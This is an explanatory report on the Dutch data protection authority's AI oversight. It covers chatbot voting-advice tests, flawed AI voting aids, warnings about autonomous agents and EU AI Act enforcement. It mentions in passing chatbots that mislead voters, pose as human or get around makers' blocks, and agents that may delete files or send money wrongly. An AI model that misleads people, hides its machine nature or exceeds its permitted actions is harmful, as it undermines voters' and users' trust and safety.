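Speaking for the AP about the test, Verdier said that chatbots "routinely miss the mark" as voting aids, so voters may unknowingly get advice that does not suit their preferences. In her view, this directly affects "the integrity of free and fair elections". She warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice because how they work is unclear and, in the Dutch text that Security Management published, not "controleerbaar" (verifiable). She also called on the makers to prevent such use.

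Verdier objects that chatbots give bad voting advice and that outsiders cannot check how they produce it. Better models could solve the first problem, but even an accurate chatbot would be impossible to check from outside. It is less clear that this alone harms an election, since nobody can inspect the reasoning of a friend or a newspaper columnist either, and voters can compare a chatbot's claims with the party manifestos. The stronger concern is that a handful of models talk to a great many voters, so one hidden distortion can push all of them the same way. If StemWijzer made a similar mistake, a journalist could trace it to a particular statement and a party's answer.

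The size of the harm depends on how many people ask for such advice and follow it. *Would you trust an AI to tell you who to vote for?*, by de León, Votta and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,220 Dutch citizens before the election. Ten percent said they were likely to ask an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues, rising to 17 percent among those aged 18 to 34. The researchers extrapolated the overall figure to about 1.8 million people. That estimate includes people who only want an issue explained, and it measures intentions, so it provides little evidence of how many votes changed.

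The AP's invented voters also differed from real users. They had a complete set of opinions, which should have made the chatbot's task easier than it is with someone who mentions only rent and immigration, but real users can ask the chatbot questions. *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht, 2026) describes an experiment with 331 users in Germany before the 2024 European elections, in which a chatbot built on GPT-4o explained the statements in a voting aid. Users valued its short, personal explanations and felt encouraged to think about their views. The AP did not test this kind of use, but it acknowledged that chatbots can make election information more accessible.

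The makers have released newer models since the AP's test. In February and March 2026, researchers in Denmark put statements from Danish candidate tests to models from six families, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Mistral. They concluded that chatbots are biased and unsuitable for political advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). However, they did not repeat the AP's test, because they asked for the models' own positions rather than for a party that suited a voter. The models also answered from their training, so the study does not show whether searching party manifestos would help. Michel Schimpf, who built the German chatbot Wahl.Chat around party manifestos, thought using them made it less biased, but conceded that a determined user could still steer it.

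StemWijzer and Kieskompas, the tools the AP uses as its standard of comparison, have weaknesses of their own. The AP insists that they offer information and not voting advice, but few users are likely to notice this distinction, and van Veggel and colleagues do not make it. They point out that the tools are based on the assumption that people vote on issues, and leave out matters such as party loyalty. Utrecht University similarly reminded voters in a flyer that politics is also about trust, people and ideology. Parties help choose StemWijzer's statements and write their own positions. In an earlier study of 60 voters, many struggled with the statements. People who do not understand a statement often pick a neutral answer, which makes the result less valid.

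A voting aid cannot tell people which party is truly best for them, but the AP's main finding does not depend on that ability. If a chatbot receives the CDA's own answers and almost never ranks the CDA first, it has failed at simple matching. Some parties are similar enough that confusing them is harmless, but that can hardly explain why two of the fifteen parties together received more than half of the first places.

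Van der Burgt wanted chatbots to decline requests for voting advice, as he said they already did with questions about mental health or improvised weapons. The comparison is optimistic, given how the companion apps had behaved in the AP's own crisis test. Makers had promised to block voting advice before, but the AP found that their measures often did not work.

### The local elections of March 2026

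Before the local elections of 18 March 2026, local media reported that AI-generated voting aids in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen were misleading voters. The aids recommended parties that were not standing or did not exist, and asked about matters outside the councils' powers. Most of the reports concerned keus.nl, a site that ran on Claude. The site's maker took it offline and called it an interesting experiment with too many flaws, according to *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker (ChristenUnie) over het bericht dat AI-gegenereerde stemhulpen kiezers misleiden* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026).

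The AP tested chatbots again for the local elections. Its warning that they ignore local parties was in the news on 12 March, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a blog post by the encrypted email company Beeble, reports that the AP tested five chatbots and that fewer than one percent of their recommendations named a specific local party. Schaap's explanation fits this result better than it fits the national one, because models have few texts to learn from about a party that exists in only one town.

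On 13 March, five days before the vote, interior minister Heerma answered questions from ChristenUnie MP Bikker (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie)*, 2026). Heerma shared the concerns and wrote that the AP's first test had helped prompt talks with chatbot companies. But no Dutch authority had the power to act against an AI voting aid that gave unreliable information. The government had always stayed out of voting aids to remain neutral in elections, and Heerma was now examining whether it should take on a role.

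The AP wants AI systems that give voting advice to meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Heerma confirmed that the Act counts systems used to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the Dutch law to enforce it was not ready. For general chatbots that people use as voting aids, the minister relied on talks with the makers and on making voters aware of the risks, so Verdier's appeal to the makers was still not binding.

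### Assistants that act for themselves

On 12 February 2026 the AP warned of serious security risks in AI agents such as OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant that was quickly gaining users. An agent can look things up, operate a computer and carry out tasks without asking at every step. If it misreads a request, it can delete files or send money to the wrong person, where a chatbot would only give a bad answer. Because an agent often has access to many apps, a security flaw can expose both accounts and private data.

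On 29 April, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Zwinkels (CDA)* (2026), state secretary Aerdts repeated the AP's advice to be very cautious with experimental assistants like OpenClaw and to keep them off systems that hold confidential or private data. A government-wide survey in 2025 found no sign that public bodies were using autonomous assistants much.

The AP expects many people to encounter AI agents without seeking them out, because companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI are building them into operating systems and browsers. It recommends giving an agent one specific task, which makes it easier to monitor, and weighing carefully which data it may see. Restricting the data makes an agent less useful, since an assistant cannot book a haircut without access to its user's calendar.

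## Preparing to enforce the EU AI Act, 2024 to December 2026

Under the AI Act, the AP is due to gain powers over many practices that it has so far mostly warned about. It can use these powers only once a Dutch law appoints it as a supervisor, and that law is late.

### Dividing the work among supervisors

The AI Act leaves most supervision to the member states. Each has to appoint market surveillance authorities, which can check an AI system at every stage, from the company that develops it to the organisation that uses it. The government asked the DCA and the RDI to work out with the other supervisors how to divide the work. They gave their final advice on 7 November 2024, in *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur, 2024).

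The supervisors wanted to deal with the law's complexity among themselves instead of passing it on to companies. An inspectorate that already checks a type of product would also check the AI in it, so the health inspectorate would cover medical devices and the food and product safety authority would cover toys. The central bank and the financial markets authority (AFM) would supervise AI in finance.

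Prohibited practices and many high-risk uses fit existing roles less well. The education inspectorate, for instance, supervises schools and would have had to learn to check the software companies that supply them. The supervisors therefore advised appointing only a few authorities for these areas, including the AP. Sector inspectorates would keep their own powers and have a say in the priorities.

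The advice reduces fragmentation but does not remove it. The supervisors gave the example of a professional machine whose AI fails and makes food unsafe. The labour inspectorate supervises such machines and the food authority supervises food, so it was not yet clear which would be responsible. The supervisors also warned that cooperation would work only if the law let them share information and the government gave them enough money.

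In a letter to parliament of 20 April 2026, the government largely adopted the advice (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen en initiatieven van de lidstaten van de Europese Unie*). It proposed ten market surveillance authorities, two of them for the courts. The AP would supervise nearly all prohibited practices, the transparency rules and most high-risk uses, including those in work, education, benefits, policing and migration. The RDI would be the central contact point, and the AP and RDI would coordinate the other authorities.

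A bank would still have several supervisors, with the AP overseeing software that selects job applicants and the AFM and the central bank overseeing software that scores borrowers. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the VVD asked why the government was spreading supervision so widely, and the right-wing party JA21 asked who would take the lead when powers overlap and how the AP and the RDI could enforce coordination. The AP had no power to overrule other supervisors when it became coordinator in 2023, and the April letter does not mention one.

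The government also wants to separate AI supervision from privacy supervision within the AP. One board member would represent AI supervision and, like other portfolio holders, would have to consent to decisions in that field. The letter does not name the member.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages.

| From | Rules | Intended supervisor |
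|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Prohibited practices | AP, with the AFM for manipulation and exploitation by financial institutions |
| February 2025 | AI literacy | None named separately |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT | European Commission |
| August 2026 | Transparency about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition | AP, with the AFM and the central bank for financial institutions |
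| December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment | Mostly the AP |

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The AP blamed the delay partly on slow preparation, because countries had not appointed or funded their supervisors and the technical standards were not ready. The requirements now apply from December 2027, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026).

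The delay gives the Netherlands sixteen more months to appoint supervisors for high-risk systems, but it does not help with the bans, which already apply, or with the transparency rules. Monterie (2026) reported in *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* that the Commission began enforcing its part of the Act on 2 August 2026.

### Prohibited practices and the case of emotion recognition

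Article 5 bans uses of AI that EU lawmakers considered too harmful to allow under any conditions. The banned uses include manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities, and building facial recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet.

The AP's fifth risk report covers emotion recognition, which the Act regulates differently depending on where an organisation uses it. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere such systems are high-risk, and since August 2026 organisations have had to tell people when they use one on them. The rules apply only to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and not to software that judges the mood of a written complaint.

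A call centre may therefore use software to detect anger in a customer's voice if it informs the customer, but it may not use the software to monitor the mood of its own staff. Since both voices are on the line, the company has to make sure the software analyses only the customer's.

EU lawmakers had two main reasons for the ban. They doubted that software can reliably read emotions, because people express them differently across cultures and situations. Employees and students also depend on the organisation that watches them, so they can hardly refuse, a problem that better technology would not solve.

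In late 2024, before the ban took effect, the AP asked organisations and experts for examples and questions about it. The AP did the same for several other prohibited practices.

### AI literacy

The AI Act also requires organisations to make sure that people who work with AI on their behalf know enough to use it responsibly. This applies to every AI system, not only to high-risk ones, and it includes contractors. The AP published a first guide in January 2025 and a second, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (2025), in October. It recommends four steps:

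1. List the AI systems in use, the risks of each, who works with them and what those people already know.
2. Set measurable goals, starting with the riskiest systems, and decide who is responsible for them.
3. Carry out the plan, for example through training, with attention and a budget from senior management.
4. Check regularly whether the goals have been met, and adjust the plan as the organisation uses more AI.

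The knowledge people need depends on their role. A developer usually understands the technology but may know less about its ethical consequences. Organisations should keep records, but they do not have to test every employee or obtain certificates. If something goes wrong, a supervisor may consider whether poor training was the cause.

Only a small share of the organisations that answered the AP's call for input in April 2025 monitored their progress. The AP assumed that many respondents were ahead of most other organisations, so the average organisation was probably doing worse.

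The guide describes the duty as it stood in October 2025. A month later the Commission proposed replacing it with a provision under which the Commission and the member states would encourage AI literacy. It is unclear whether the final amendment did this. If it did, the four steps would still be sensible advice for employers, but a supervisor could no longer treat poor training as a breach in itself.

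The AP surveyed 1,600 companies and found that many were unsure whether they used algorithms to process personal data. Many depended on software suppliers and did not understand the legal requirements well. Verdier responded that businesses need knowledge and practical support to make informed and lawful decisions, according to *Dutch DPA Calls for Stronger Business Oversight of Algorithms and AI Use*, a 2025 blog post by the consultancy Aphaia. She added that companies wanted more knowledge and that the AP would work with them to provide it.

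### An employer that uses AI to select applicants

Suppose a logistics company buys a system that ranks CVs, has applicants play an online game and lets a virtual recruiter interview the best of them.

The GDPR already applies to all of this, including Article 22 if the system rejects people without meaningful human intervention. The AP can investigate and impose fines now.

Some AI Act rules also apply. If the virtual recruiter reads emotions from applicants' faces, the company risks breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work. Since August 2026, applicants must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine.

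From December 2027 the system will also have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data and documentation. Its maker may generally assess compliance without an outside certifier. In its sixth risk report, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked makers to prepare to establish that the system helps to find the most suitable candidate, that it does not discriminate, and that they can explain its assessment to the applicant.

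The first task may be the hardest. The AP noted that outsiders cannot tell how some online tests predict whether someone suits a job. It also found a test that gave the employer more detailed results than it gave the applicant, which makes the assessment hard for the applicant to contest.

The AP wants the whole procedure to be fair, not only each step. Suppose two groups of applicants are equally suitable, but each of three steps lets through 80 percent of one group and 72 percent of the other. After all three steps, 51 percent of the first group remain, but only 37 percent of the second. The maker of the tool used at each step could call that step's gap small, and only the employer would see the total.

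The employer must have competent, trained staff oversee the system. A public body, or a company that provides public services such as healthcare or public transport, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it starts using certain high-risk systems. In the assessment, it identifies how the system could harm people, for example through unequal treatment, and decides how to address this. It then reports to the supervisor. The logistics company would not have to do this for recruitment, but a hospital might.

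In August 2026, the AP advised organisations to start practising. It published an explanation and invited them to join a pilot in which they could try out the European reporting template and get feedback.

The AP would supervise the recruitment system, probably in cooperation with the labour inspectorate. It knows little about which systems employers use, because no complete public overview exists. During 2026 it planned to learn more about this and to check whether job platforms meet the transparency rules of the Digital Services Act, another EU law.

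### What the AP can enforce without a Dutch law

On 16 March 2026 the AP urged the new government to implement the AI Act faster. It warned that AI risks had grown and that organisations often labelled AI systems as just algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Organisations that make this mistake may overlook the AI Act. The AP had just given its lowest rating to the rules and powers for supervision.

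Five weeks later the government opened a six-week public consultation on the draft implementing law. The draft adds no national requirements to those of the AI Act, as Conventus Law noted. Wolfsen welcomed it as a big step and was pleased that the government had adopted almost all of the advice, according to Security Management.

The government accepted that the law would be late because it wanted to design the supervision carefully. The intended supervisors first had to report whether they could carry out their tasks, and the AFM did so on 11 June in its *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026). The cabinet then has to revise the bill, ask the Council of State for advice and secure all the funding before it can submit the bill to parliament, where both chambers have to pass it.

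In mid-November members of parliament were still debating what the supervision would require. El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.*, proposed an inventory of those needs. It is unclear how far the bill has progressed since the summer, but so many steps remain that it is very unlikely to take effect before 2027.

Companies must obey the AI Act in the meantime, because EU regulations apply directly, but the AP does not yet have the enforcement powers the Act provides. It can act under the GDPR when an organisation uses personal data unlawfully, unfairly or without transparency, and it can consider discrimination and the protection of children.

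The GDPR already covers some of the practices that the AI Act prohibits. In 2024 the AP used it to fine the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces from the internet, which the AI Act now also bans. The GDPR also applies to an employer that analyses the faces of its staff, because this involves processing personal data. It is less useful against manipulative systems that use no personal data and the chatbots that the AP criticised for posing as human. The consumer authority can act against companies that use algorithms to mislead consumers, but its powers do not cover every case.

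### Too little money or too little enforcement?

The AP has long argued that it cannot carry out all its legal tasks properly on its budget. Monterie reported that the €3.1 million cut for 2027 is smaller than the government had planned a year earlier, but that the budget is due to fall further, from €56.8 million in 2027 to €49.4 million in 2030. That is about half of the €100 million the AP says it needs.

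In 2025 the AP received over 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations, 75 percent more than the year before (van Trigt, 2026, *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's*). AI supervision adds to this workload. The economics ministry gave the RDI and the DCA a combined €3.1 million to prepare for it in 2024, the government told the Tweede Kamer (2024). In April 2026 the government still left open whether supervisors would get extra money for the new tasks or have to set other priorities within their existing budgets.

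The AP's figure of €100 million is hard to test. In its reply to an evaluation of the AP, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Zelfstandige bestuursorganen* (2025), the government said the AP's budget had doubled in five years to about €49 million. It could not say whether that was enough, because nobody had measured what the AP achieved with the money. The AP agreed to develop indicators with the ministry. Its budget is planned to return to roughly the 2025 level in 2030, before adjusting for inflation.

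Researchers at Tilburg University and the consultancy Berenschot carried out the evaluation, *Evaluatie Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (Zouridis, Leenes and colleagues, 2024). They studied the years 2018 to 2023 and held about thirty interviews. They concluded that the AP had widened its mission from protecting personal data to protecting citizens in the digital world, but could not yet fulfil that wider mission. The AP could count its fines and investigations but could not show how they affected people's protection.

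The researchers found that the AP seemed to behave as if it stood above the other supervisors, and that closer cooperation would have made supervision more effective. They did not assess the AP's coordination of AI supervision, but such behaviour is a poor starting point for it, because the AP has to coordinate nine other authorities and cannot overrule them.

Many interviewees wanted the AP to act less like a judge and give more practical help. Amnesty International and Bits of Freedom want nearly the opposite. In their letter to the new chair, they argued that the time for raising awareness is over and that organisations know their legal duties but refuse to change. One of their examples was the police's use of facial recognition.

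This only partly conflicts with Verdier's view. She was talking about businesses, many of which did not even know whether they used such algorithms, and guidance can help them. The two groups wrote mainly about government bodies, which have had years of warnings. The tax administration was still breaking privacy rules in November 2026, after two record fines. More guidance is unlikely to fix that, and since the fines did not either, the AP would also need staff to follow up on its decisions.

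### A new chair

Potjewijd succeeded Wolfsen on 1 August 2026 for a five-year term. He had spent 27 years at the law firm De Brauw Blackstone Westbroek, where his clients included TikTok and Uber. The AP fined Uber €290 million in 2024, its highest fine ever.

Bits of Freedom and other critics felt this work damaged the credibility a chair of the AP needs. Others considered it useful expertise, and Monterie noted that Wolfsen, a former mayor of Utrecht, had started with little knowledge of privacy law. Verdier welcomed the appointment. According to DutchNews.nl, she valued his outside perspective and his drive to defend democracy and human rights.
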